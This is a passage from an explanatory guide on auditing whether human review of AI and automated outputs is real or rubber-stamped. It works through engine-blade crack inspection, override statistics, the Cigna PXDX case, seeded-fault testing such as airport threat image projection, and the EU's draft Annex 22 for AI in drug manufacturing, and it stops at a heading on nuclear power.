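The calculation rests on assumptions that the auditor should check:

- **The shop measured p without relying on overrides.** If it counts only the errors its engineers report, engineers who never override anything will make the software look perfect.
- **Engineers reviewed every result, and d describes this software's errors.** Engineers may study every image and still override nothing if they overlook the same faint cracks as the software.
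- **Errors are independent.** If a dirty lens spoils ten engines in a row, errors come in groups. With the same 2 percent average, there is then about a 13 percent chance of no errors at all in 1,000 results.
- **The log records every override.** An engineer who suspects a crack might retake the photograph and run the software again until it marks the crack, and the log would then show agreement.

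Override counts between zero and 16 are harder to interpret. Four overrides in 1,000 results could mean that the shop reviews only a quarter of the results, that it reviews all of them but catches only 20 percent of the errors, or that its software is wrong for 0.5 percent of engines. The count depends on the product of the error rate, the review share and the detection rate, so the auditor needs other evidence to separate the three.

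### Why a high override rate proves little

Suppose the log shows 60 overrides for 1,000 engines, nearly four times the expected number. The engineers are clearly not accepting every result from the software, but in many of those 60 cases they may have replaced sound blades. To find out, the auditor needs to know whether the software was right in each case.

| | Engineer accepted the result | Engineer overrode it | Total |
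|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Software right | 925 | 55 | 980 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Engineers overrode 5 of the 20 wrong results, so the share of errors caught is 25 percent. Of their 60 overrides, only those 5, or about 8 percent, were justified.

A second shop might have only 20 overrides, 16 of them justified. It would score 80 percent on both measures and let four cracks through, compared with 15 in the first shop. Engineers who overrode 60 results at random would catch about 6 percent of the errors, and about 2 percent of their overrides would be justified. The engineers in the first shop do better than that but still miss most of the cracks.

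The share of errors caught matters more for safety, but the auditor should also watch how often engineers object to sound blades, because a shop that keeps replacing them will eventually want its engineers to object less.

Real software also marks sound blades as cracked. The shop should count those cases in a separate table, because engineers can reject many false marks without searching an unmarked blade for cracks.

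### Re-examining accepted results

The shop can usually fill in the override column, because someone can inspect a blade closely after removing it. It knows only the total for the other column, 940 results that nobody questioned. The shop can't calculate the share of errors caught until someone finds out how many of those results were wrong.

Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of accepted results for cracks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI, to detect rubber-stamping, or approval without real review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI companies' own research, goes further. It proposes that companies take random sets of AI outputs and record what human review each one received, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defect came to light. An engine shop might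 not discover a missed crack until the engine's next visit, so it can't rely on later discoveries alone.

The person who re-examines the images should not know what the software or the first engineer concluded, because either conclusion could sway them. The auditor should remove the signature and the software's marks, and mix in some engines with confirmed cracks in a random order. If the sample contains only engines that passed, the second examiner can guess that the first answer was always "no crack". When the second examiner reports a new crack, a further inspection of the blade can show whether it is real, if the engine is still available.

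Both examiners could still miss a crack in the same blurred photograph, so the auditor could have a few engines photographed again before they leave the shop.

Finding rare errors also requires a large sample. If nobody had actually reviewed the results, 2 percent of those accepted would be wrong, and the auditor would need to sample about 150 accepted results for a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. But the second examiner will also overlook some cracks. If they find 42 percent of those the software missed, the auditor would need about 355 engines, more than the shop inspects in a year. Examining them at 27 minutes each would take nearly 160 hours.

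Finding one missed crack wouldn't prove that the reviews had failed either. Even if engineers caught 80 percent of the software's errors, four wrong results would remain among the 984 they accepted, and a sample of 150 would have a nearly even chance of including at least one. A small shop can get stronger evidence by combining several years' samples, pooling results with other shops that use the same software version, or planting known errors among real cases.

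The auditor can find more missed cracks with the same effort by choosing engines with dirty blades, low software confidence or very short reviews. Such a sample will overstate the overall error rate, so the auditor should report its results separately from those of a random sample.

A fixed sampling percentage can mislead in a different way. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while the share that people check falls from 10 to 5 percent. The article argues that this weakens oversight. It does weaken protection against individual errors, because 4,750 decisions a week go unchecked, up from 900, but checking 250 decisions gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than checking 100. The article also recommends more checking after events such as a model change or a sudden rise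 in overrides, which makes sense both for catching individual errors and for estimating the error rate.

### Comparing review times with the least time needed

Review times can help even when the software makes very few errors. The auditor first needs to know how quickly a competent person could do the work. The auditor can estimate this by asking the shop's fastest reliable engineer to examine 80 images, some with known cracks, on the shop's own screen. If that engineer needs six seconds an image, the minimum for an engine with 80 images is eight minutes.

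Review times can rule out a full review more reliably than they can confirm one. An engineer who had all 80 images open for a total of three minutes almost certainly did not search them properly, but one who had them open for 27 minutes might have searched them or might have been doing something else.

The auditor also has to know how review time was measured. An engineer might examine three engines carefully and then approve all three within ten seconds, so the gaps between approvals would make the reviews look rushed. Another engine might wait in the queue for six hours and then get a one-minute review, but a log that recorded only arrival and approval would make the review appear to have taken six hours. Records of when the engineer opened and closed each image are much more useful than either measure.

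Idle screens can distort the average review time. Suppose nine inspections take two minutes each, and in the tenth the engineer leaves an image open for four hours. The mean is almost 26 minutes, close to the time a careful search takes, while the median is two minutes. The auditor should look at the individual times and ask how the system handles long idle periods.

An auditor can check total workload without relying on clicks. If one engineer approved 30 engines in an eight-hour shift, careful searches at 27 minutes each would have taken 13.5 hours. The auditor needs only the signatures for this calculation, but should ask whether a colleague did some of the searching.

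### Approval times at Cigna

The best-known case in which approval times raised doubts about human review comes from US health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of conditions for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

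According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through this system in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said signing a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

The denial counts raise the same doubt without relying on the 1.2-second average. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Even working 40 eight-hour days with no other duties, this doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

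Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna says that PXDX covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94 percent of the claims automatically, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. It describes the system as simple code matching without algorithms or AI, and says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

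Patients have sued Cigna, alleging in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that doctors only rubber-stamped the denials. Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a denial. The court had already dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. The parties were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026.

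If the figures are right, they are strong evidence that doctors did not read individual patient files. They are weaker evidence against the narrower review Cigna describes, because checking two codes takes less time than reading a file. Even so, 1.2 seconds would be very short for checking two codes. As in the engine shop, an auditor has to establish what the review was supposed to include before working out how long it should take.

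Appeals could not have shown reliably how often the denials were wrong. ProPublica found a company document estimating that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. In a different Cigna programme, for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage plans, patients appealed about one denial in five and won about 80 percent of those appeals, according to a congressional letter quoted in a later ProPublica article. But people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 80 percent figure does not apply to the denials nobody challenged, and a random sample of denials would be much better evidence.

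### Published indicators of effective review

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary playbook for managing AI risks. It suggests that organisations document how much human oversight an AI system receives and keep statistics on overrides, reported errors, complaints, response times and how disputes were settled. It also suggests tracking exceptions and escalations (cases referred to a higher authority).

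*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken their control in practice. It proposes measuring the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, including time, competence and real power to halt the system, and gives at least one indicator for each.

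| Indicator | Proposed by | What the engine shop could measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate against measured error rate | Ghanem | Overrides compared with the number that p and d predict | A small sample may contain no errors. |
| Median review time against time available, and queue length | Ghanem | Time spent on the images compared with the time before the engine has to leave | An open image may have nobody in front of it. |
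| Judgements recorded before the machine's result, and disagreement rate | Ghanem | Share of engines with an earlier verdict, and how often it differs from the software's | An engineer can enter "no crack" without looking. |
| Override quality | *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* | Share of overrides that were justified | Engineers may override only the obvious errors. |
| Complaints and response times | NIST | Customers' reports of missed cracks, and how quickly the shop acts | A crack may not come to light for years. |
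| Power to change the outcome | *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* | Whether engines that engineers rejected stayed in the shop | If nobody rejected an engine, there is nothing to check. |

To detect shared blind spots, Ghanem also proposes dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the machine's errors by their miss rate on errors from other sources. In the earlier example of plain and faint cracks, engineers missed 58 percent of the cracks the software had missed, but only 16 percent of all cracks, which gives a ratio of about 3.6. A ratio of one would mean the software's errors were no harder for the engineers to catch than any others. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's answer first, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

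When people have too little time to review each output properly, Ghanem would let the machine act within strict limits and have people check a sample afterwards, but only if someone can reverse the actions or an independent test can verify them. Ghanem predicts that such sampling would catch more errors than rushed approval of every output, though the paper reports no experiment. An engine shop with 300 engines a year has less reason to rely on sampling, because it can review each one properly and may be unable to reverse the consequences of a missed crack.

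None of these indicators has an accepted pass mark. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST and based on three workshops and 87 papers, concluded that validated methods for monitoring AI in use are only beginning to emerge. It also concluded that experts have not settled how often to monitor or how to balance automated and human checks. The engine shop therefore has to justify its own thresholds from its measured error rate and timed trials.

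### When an indicator becomes a target

Suppose a manager hears that auditors expect 16 overrides per 1,000 results and makes this a target. Engineers who review nothing can meet it by overriding 16 results at random. On average they would catch only a third of a crack, but their override rate would match the target. An auditor who checked the overridden blades would notice that almost none were cracked. The engineers could then override only results where the crack was obvious. Nearly every override would be justified, but the faint cracks would go undetected unless the auditor also checked a sample of accepted results.

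A minimum review time can reward engineers for leaving images open, and it penalises those who work quickly and well. Speed targets encourage faster reviews. ProPublica reported that Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PXDX cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against throughput measures that make overriding bad for someone's career. In an engine shop, an engineer who stops to question a result will inspect fewer engines that night.

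The same source recommends requiring reviewers to document their reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree. This makes it slightly harder to accept a result without thinking, but engineers can paste the same sentence into every record. An auditor can search for repeated wording, but careful engineers may also repeat themselves, since "no cracks seen" can be a complete description of a clean engine.

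Shops can reduce gaming by using the indicators to choose which inspections to examine more closely, and by keeping them out of individual targets and bonuses. The auditor should choose the samples and compare measures that are hard to improve together without examining the images, such as the share of errors caught and the share of overrides that were justified. An engineer can much more easily raise the number of overrides or the minutes on screen.

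### Which results reach a reviewer

All these figures can look good even when the software sends reviewers only some of its results. According to Cigna, its doctors saw only the claims whose codes did not match. Even careful review could not have caught a claim that the software wrongly paid.

Many organisations have people review only the outputs with the lowest confidence scores. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the effect of such a rule depends on technical choices. Yorke used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Eight versions of the set-up were all between 68.2 and 70.3 percent accurate, but flagging every output with a confidence score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9 and 41.0 percent of outputs to a reviewer, depending on the version.

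| Set-up | Accuracy overall | Share flagged for review | Accuracy of the unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 69.6% | 36.0% | 83.6% |
| Model writes out its reasoning first | 68.5% | 0.9% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that about 65 percent of the errors would have reached a reviewer under the default set-up, and less than 2 percent under the other. The difference may be partly technical, because the score for the second set-up may have come from a point before the model's final answer. Yorke did not test any reviewers, and some of the human labels may be wrong. But an organisation that adopted the rule without checking it could have made the same mistake.

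Checking only the cases on which several models agree creates a similar problem. When Yorke kept only the questions that all eight versions labelled identically, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, though no labels had changed. On 191 questions, all eight versions chose the same label but the human coders chose a different one.

If reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors that reached them, they would correct about 52 percent of all errors under the default set-up and about 1 percent under the other. A catch rate calculated only from the cases they saw would be 80 percent for both. An auditor should therefore draw the sample from the software's complete list of results and count any result that never reached a person as unreviewed.

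## Testing reviewers with known errors and watching them work

An auditor may need to recheck accepted results for more than 300 engines to be reasonably sure of finding one crack that the software missed. It is much quicker to use seeded faults, which are known errors that a tester places among real cases to measure whether reviewers find them. The tester knows where every seeded fault is, so can count misses as easily as catches.

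DARPA, a US defence research agency, used this method to test machines in a 2025 software security contest. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws, but no one can say what share of all the real flaws that was.

### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports test their security screeners in the same way. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which almost never appear, so threat image projection (TIP) adds images of them. The X-ray machine either inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, or shows a stored image of a whole bag with a threat inside.

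*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the EU's technical rules for TIP. The January 2020 version required inserted threats to appear in varying positions and without warning to the screener. If the machine used whole-bag images, the screener had to be unable to see the real bags going in, and the image library had to be large enough that a screener would not normally see the same image twice within 12 months.

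The screener learns the result from a message on the screen, which appears in four situations:

- the screener reported a threat and it was a test image
- the screener missed a test image
- the screener reported a threat and there was no test image, so it may be real
- the machine tried to insert an image and visibly failed

In the first two cases the test image stays on the screen with the message until the screener clears it. Each screener logs in with a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. A TIP administrator manages the settings, and the authority regularly checks that the images are realistic and up to date.

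Under the UK version of the European Commission regulation, threat image projection (TIP) can also meet the requirement for recurrent image training, but only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of working hours on equipment that uses the library. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the approved libraries.

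Screeners need more than a good TIP score to stay certified. Since January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required X-ray screeners in the EU who renew their certification to pass both a standardised image test and a test or interview on theory. They must also pass either a practical test or an evaluation of their performance at work, which could draw on TIP results.

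### What airports have learned from it

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the test images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The score can mislead, because screeners who learn to spot flawed or unrealistic test images can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. In the same study, 51 screeners rated 600 test images from the airport's machines. They judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent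 of those with the threat in a bag.

Other tests have produced far worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. That figure and the 88 percent detection rate come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how much TIP scores overstate screeners' performance. An airport couldn't work that out from TIP scores alone either.

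TIP may also improve performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not, although the airports may have differed in other ways. TIP results can also show when screeners' attention fails. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. The US government classifies its TIP performance data, so outside researchers can't easily check how well the system works there.

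### Seeding faults in the blade inspection

An engine shop could adapt the method to its crack-detection software. The shop would have to plant wrong software results as well as cracked blades, because the engineer's job is to notice when the software's result doesn't match the image.

| What the engineer sees | Where the shop gets it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A cracked blade that the software reports as clean | Old photographs of confirmed cracks that the current version misses | Whether the engineer searches unmarked blades |
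| A sound blade that the software marks as cracked | Past false marks, such as streaks of soot | Whether the engineer follows a wrong mark |
| A blurred photograph that the software reports as clean | Photographs that engineers rejected and retook | Whether the engineer notices that there is too little evidence |
| A sound blade that the software reports as clean | Blades that passed a closer inspection | How often the engineer raises a false alarm |

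Most of the seeded faults should be unmarked cracks, because those errors are the most dangerous. The shop could produce them more easily by deleting the software's marks from cracks it found. But the software tends to find the plainer cracks, so the engineers' score would be too high. Drawing cracks onto clean photographs risks the same visible flaws that give away TIP images.

A shop whose software makes about six such errors a year can't build a useful library alone. Several shops with the same software could share one, and an authority could approve it, as the UK government does for TIP. The software's supplier should not have access to the photographs. If the supplier trained the next version on them, that version would learn to find those particular cracks, and the photographs would no longer represent its errors. Ghanem recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly,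 since anyone who knows the contents can prepare for them.

Inserting the fault is awkward because the engineer often takes the photographs and would recognize an extra engine on the screen as a test. For the same reason, EU rules on whole-bag test images require that screeners can't see the real bags. Instead of adding an engine, the shop can replace one of the 80 photographs and the software's result for that blade. The substitute has to match the other 79 in engine type, camera, lighting and dirt.

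After the engineer records a verdict on every blade, the system reveals which photograph was a test. It then shows the real photograph of that blade, and the engineer must record a new verdict before signing, so every real blade still gets a review.

Test images and results must be stored separately from the service record. A test must not trigger an order for a replacement blade, change the engine's history or count in the supplier's statistics. At the end of each shift, somebody should check that the system has removed every test image it inserted. The shop should keep a note that the test took place, so that an investigator who finds two photographs of blade 41 in the log can tell why.

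All the engineers should know that the shop runs tests, what it measures and how it will use the results, but not when a test will happen. An administrator from the compliance monitoring function can choose the faults and the dates. The production manager and the shift supervisor should not know them, because either might warn a colleague. Someone who can cancel a test must be reachable on every shift. The authority should be able to inspect the whole plan.

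A test normally stops when the engineer has given all the verdicts. It should stop at once if the engineer reports the seeded crack to anyone else, finds a real crack in the same engine or has to hand the job over. If a test image reaches a service record, or a real photograph goes unreviewed because of a test, the shop should suspend all seeding until it has found the cause.

### Testing engineers with and without the software

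An engineer who misses a seeded crack may be unable to see it, or may have stopped looking because the software reported no cracks in the blade. To find out which, the shop has to test engineers with and without the software's results.

It can do this in a training room, away from real engines. Suppose several shops pool 200 photographs of cracks that the software misses, mix them with photographs of sound blades and divide them at random into two sets. Half the engineers judge the first set unaided and the second with the software's wrong results. The others do the reverse, so neither condition benefits if one set is easier.

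If the engineers find 70 percent of the cracks unaided and 50 percent with the software, the software's wrong results lower their detection rate by 20 percentage points. Having them record a verdict before they see the results might recover most of that loss. It won't help them find the 30 percent they miss unaided, which may require better photographs or more practice. But if the test has only 30 cracks in each condition, the engineers would find 21 unaided and 15 with the software, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

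Ghanem proposes using both kinds of result as regular indicators. The unaided score shows whether reviewers are still competent, and the score on seeded faults during normal work shows whether they are still checking.

Testing the engineer and the software only as a team, and only on ordinary cracks, would be a mistake. If the software finds 95 percent of the cracks and the engineer accepts every mark, the team scores at least 95 percent, even if the engineer never opens an unmarked image.

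### How many seeded faults are enough

Suppose engineers find all 30 seeded faults in a test. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when m is 9.5 percent. A perfect score on 30 faults therefore allows a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. When there are no misses, an auditor can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of faults.

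| Seeded faults | Missed | Highest true miss rate the result allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |

If the shop's safety case assumes that engineers catch at least 80 percent of the software's errors, the test supports that assumption at the same confidence only if they miss no more than 6 of 60 seeded faults. At the seventh miss, the shop can stop the test and start looking for the cause, although seven misses don't prove that the detection rate is below 80 percent.

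These figures assume that each fault is an independent trial and that the set represents the software's real errors. An auditor would learn little more from sixty versions of the same crack than from one.

A group result can also hide a weak reviewer. Suppose six engineers each get ten faults. If five engineers find all of theirs and the sixth finds half, the group misses five of 60 and passes. The shop should follow up the sixth engineer's result, but ten faults are too few to judge anyone by. An engineer who normally catches 90 percent of faults has about a 26 percent chance of missing at least two out of ten.

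### Why frequent seeding can flatter the result

A shop that inspects 300 engines a year and wants 60 test results in that time has to plant a known error in one engine in five. If the software misses a crack in 2 percent of engines, engineers would normally meet such an error about six times a year. During the test they would meet one about 66 times, and people are more reliable at finding things that appear more often.

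In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of images did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report one, but not consistently worse at telling targets from other objects. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

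The average effect may be too large, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Effects were also larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right, which an engineer seldom learns. On the other hand, most of the studies used targets in 2 to 5 percent of images. At one missed crack in 50 engines, the engineer has to find one photograph in 4,000, a far lower rate than in almost all of these experiments.

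Seeding can counteract the effect, at least for the kind of fault planted. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two different letters, one of which made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Their detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. Searching for letters is much simpler than inspecting blades, but seeding only cracks at the blade's edge may not make engineers better at finding cracks near the root.

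A high score from a year when the shop seeded many faults can be accurate for that year but too optimistic for the next. Engineers will probably stay alert if the shop keeps seeding at the same rate, as airports do, and the score will remain a fair guide for the kinds of fault it seeds. If the shop stops seeding after the test, the detection rate may fall, and the shop should no longer use the old figure in its safety case.

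Seeding 12 engines a year would disturb normal conditions less, but collecting 60 results would take five years, and the software would change in the meantime. Several shops using the same version could reach 60 sooner by pooling their results. A shop can also compare how often engineers miss a fault that comes soon after another with how often they miss one that comes after months without any. If they miss more after the long gaps, the shop's overall score is too high.

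It would be safer to use seeded errors mainly to measure reviews. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones but also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

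### Watching people work

Seeded faults measure how often reviewers miss an error, but seldom explain why. For that, somebody has to watch them or talk to them.

**A line operations safety audit (LOSA)** puts a trained observer in the cockpit's spare seat on an ordinary flight. The observer notes the difficulties the crew meets, the errors they make and how they deal with both. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with US airlines in the 1990s. Crews can refuse an observer, the notes contain no names, and the airline agrees not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. Airlines and repair shops have since adapted the method for maintenance.

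In the engine shop, an observer could see whether an engineer is looking at an open image or at a phone. The observer might also notice a planner asking every ten minutes when the engine will be ready, or an experienced colleague telling a new engineer not to bother with the clean images. None of this would appear in the software's log. Two observers should watch some of the same inspections and compare notes, because they may disagree about whether an engineer looked carefully or only glanced.

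**A simulator exercise with a failing aid** shows how people respond to a failure that may not happen in real work for years. The instructor can make the aid stop, give a plausible wrong answer or get gradually worse, then record how long the person takes to notice, what they check and whether they can take over. Industry experts suggested such tests to the auditors who examined the FAA's oversight of pilot monitoring in 2016.

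The exercise is also a good test of human control. The shop could use a copy of its own screen and have an engineer reject an engine at a simulated 4 a.m., with no manager available and a customer waiting. After the first failure, participants will be looking for another, so the first is the most informative and the shop should report it separately.

In a **reconstruction interview**, an engineer goes back over one recent decision. Psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed a well-known version in the 1980s by studying how fire commanders made decisions. The interviewer first asks for the whole story, then builds a timeline. At each point where the engineer could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what they noticed, what they expected to see, and what would have changed their mind.

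Such an interview can uncover a misunderstanding that looks like careful work in the log, such as an engineer's belief that a grey border means the software has checked the image. It can also reveal that the engineer had a doubt but didn't record it because the last person to delay an engine got into trouble. It is weaker evidence of what the engineer looked at, because people can misremember. The interviewer should talk to the engineer within a day or two, hear their account before showing them the log, and ask about any differences without assuming that they are lying.

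### Safety, deception and trust

The most serious objection to seeding is that it could endanger an aircraft. An engineer who has just found a planted crack may search the remaining blades less carefully, or may dismiss a real crack as another test. The shop can reduce the second risk with a rule, borrowed from TIP, that engineers treat every suspected crack as real until the system identifies it as a test. The first risk is harder to remove, which is a reason to reveal the test only after the engineer has recorded a verdict on all 80 blades. If the shop can't guarantee that the engineer will also review the real photograph, it should seed faults only in the training room, where the results will be less realistic but no real engine is at risk.

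Seeding also deceives engineers, though only for a few minutes. This seems acceptable when they have agreed to the programme in advance and learn the truth before they sign. Workshops already accept unannounced audits for a similar reason. Secret tests would be much harder to defend, because engineers who discovered one might reasonably wonder what else on their screens was false.

An airport can take a screener with a low TIP score off X-ray work until the screener has retrained, while a LOSA report doesn't identify the crew. The airport's approach is easier to justify when screeners see test images often, because a low score is then unlikely to be bad luck. An engine shop that tests each engineer with ten known faults a year doesn't have that much evidence. It should use group results to judge the inspection process, offer practice to an engineer who misses several faults, and consider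 removing someone from inspection work only after a longer test.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording improved people's detection overall but didn't remove the extra difficulty of finding rare targets. LOSA's promise of anonymity may make crews behave more naturally, but the least careful crews may also be the most likely to refuse an observer. Good performance under observation is therefore weak evidence of how people work on an ordinary night, but poor performance is much stronger evidence, because an engineer who skips the unmarked blades in front of an observer probably skips them when alone too.

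## How medicines, nuclear and road-vehicle regulators check human supervision

Drug makers already use known defects to test some of their product inspectors. Under the EU's guidance on sterile medicines, anyone who checks filled containers by eye should requalify at least once a year on samples from the company's own library of defects, such as cracked glass or floating particles. The test should take worst-case conditions into account, including line speed and fatigue. An engine shop would be using much the same method if it tested its inspectors by adding photographs of cracked blades to the ones they review.

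### Medicines: the operator as a manual process

Suppose a factory fills 20,000 vials of an injectable medicine. Cameras photograph each vial, and software accepts it, rejects it or passes it to an operator, who decides. A senior employee, the Qualified Person, later certifies the batch for sale. If the software and the operator both miss a vial containing slivers of glass, a patient may be injured.

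In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, drafted rules for AI used in making medicines. The draft, *Annex 22*, would become part of the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which inspectors use when they visit a factory. It covers AI in "critical" applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these applications must stop learning before they enter service and must always give the same output for the same input. The draft therefore rules out generative AI, including large language models, for critical work.

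These conditions make a decision easier to reconstruct by letting an inspector rerun the model on the same photograph. The answer can still be wrong, because the model may miss the same sliver of glass every time.

The draft allows a company to test a model less if an operator will check the model's output. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the checks, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". It may also need a procedure for reviewing or testing every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company tested the model.

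Aviation has a similar trade-off: a full and independent check may replace tool qualification. But the draft for drug makers is more explicit about the operator's role. If the company relies on the operator to catch the model's errors, an inspector can ask for the operator's results as well as a training certificate. However, the draft doesn't define how much testing a company can drop before these duties begin, and it sets no minimum for the operator's performance. Checking only for consistency would not catch an operator who accepts every vial.

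Reviewing every output would also be slow. Inspectors of injectable medicines conventionally look at each container for about five seconds against a white background and five against a black one. At that rate, one inspector would need about 56 hours to check 20,000 vials. Most factories would rather show the operator only the doubtful vials, and the draft suggests that a model could mark a result "undecided" when its confidence is very low. An operator who sees only those vials can't catch a defective one that the model accepted with high confidence, so the company has to control those errors by testing the model.

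A drug maker also needs to know how well its people did the job before, because the draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors found 85 percent of known defects, for example, a model that finds 80 percent would fail. An engine shop that had never tested its engineers could not make this comparison. Even where the comparison is possible, it doesn't show how many defects the model and the people would find together.

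### Audit trails in a drug factory

In drug manufacturing, an audit trail is an automatic computer record of who changed or deleted data, and when. Under the existing EU guidance on computerised systems, Annex 11, companies should review these trails regularly. A reviewer might find that someone deleted a failed laboratory result and repeated the test until it passed.

The draft Annex 22 would extend this practice to the data used to test a model. If a company sets aside test photographs before training begins, the draft would bar its developers from ever accessing them and require the system to log every access and change. An inspector could then check whether anyone had trained the model on the test photographs. Companies would have to keep these logs with the other test documents.

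But an audit trail designed to detect tampering may not reveal a missing review. Suppose an operator accepts 300 undecided vials in four minutes, less than a second each, and changes nothing. A trail of changes and deletions may look normal. The separate record of human checking would have to show each acceptance and how long the operator spent on it, but the draft doesn't list what that record must contain. The accompanying revision of the EU's documentation rules, described in GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide*, clarifies how companies should manage electronic records and signatures, but even a well-managed signature doesn't prove that anyone looked at the vial.

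For less critical work, such as drafting a training document, the draft allows generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its outputs are suitable. Companies "may" consider the annex's other principles where they apply, so the requirement to monitor how well people check is weakest for generative models, whose outputs vary most.

### The unfinished annex

The consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2025. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents objected to banning particular technologies and wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, EMA was reassessing the exclusion of generative AI when it called a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs updated on 19 October, still described the text as a consultation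 draft.

The respondents have a reasonable argument. Human inspectors are inconsistent too, and drug makers manage this by testing inspectors on known defects. A company could test a language model in a similar way. However, a test of vial photographs has a limited range of inputs and two or three possible answers. A language model that assesses a manufacturing fault can be wrong in many more ways, and an operator has to read the underlying evidence to find the error. A risk-based rule would need to address that difference, and naming a responsible person would not be enough.

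Until the annex is final, inspectors have to rely on general rules. Scilife, a supplier of quality management software, cites Annex 11 and the existing guidance on validation and risk management. It also reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration included a subsection titled "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing" in a warning letter. Regulators can evidently act against misuse of AI without a dedicated annex. In Europe, a serious failure can lead to a recall, a public statement that the factory does not comply with GMP, or suspension of its manufacturing authorisation.

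Inspectors will also need to understand the evidence. The PIC/S Committee supported a new expert group on AI at its November 2026 meeting, according to a news item published alongside Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*.

### Nuclear power: supervision inside the safety case

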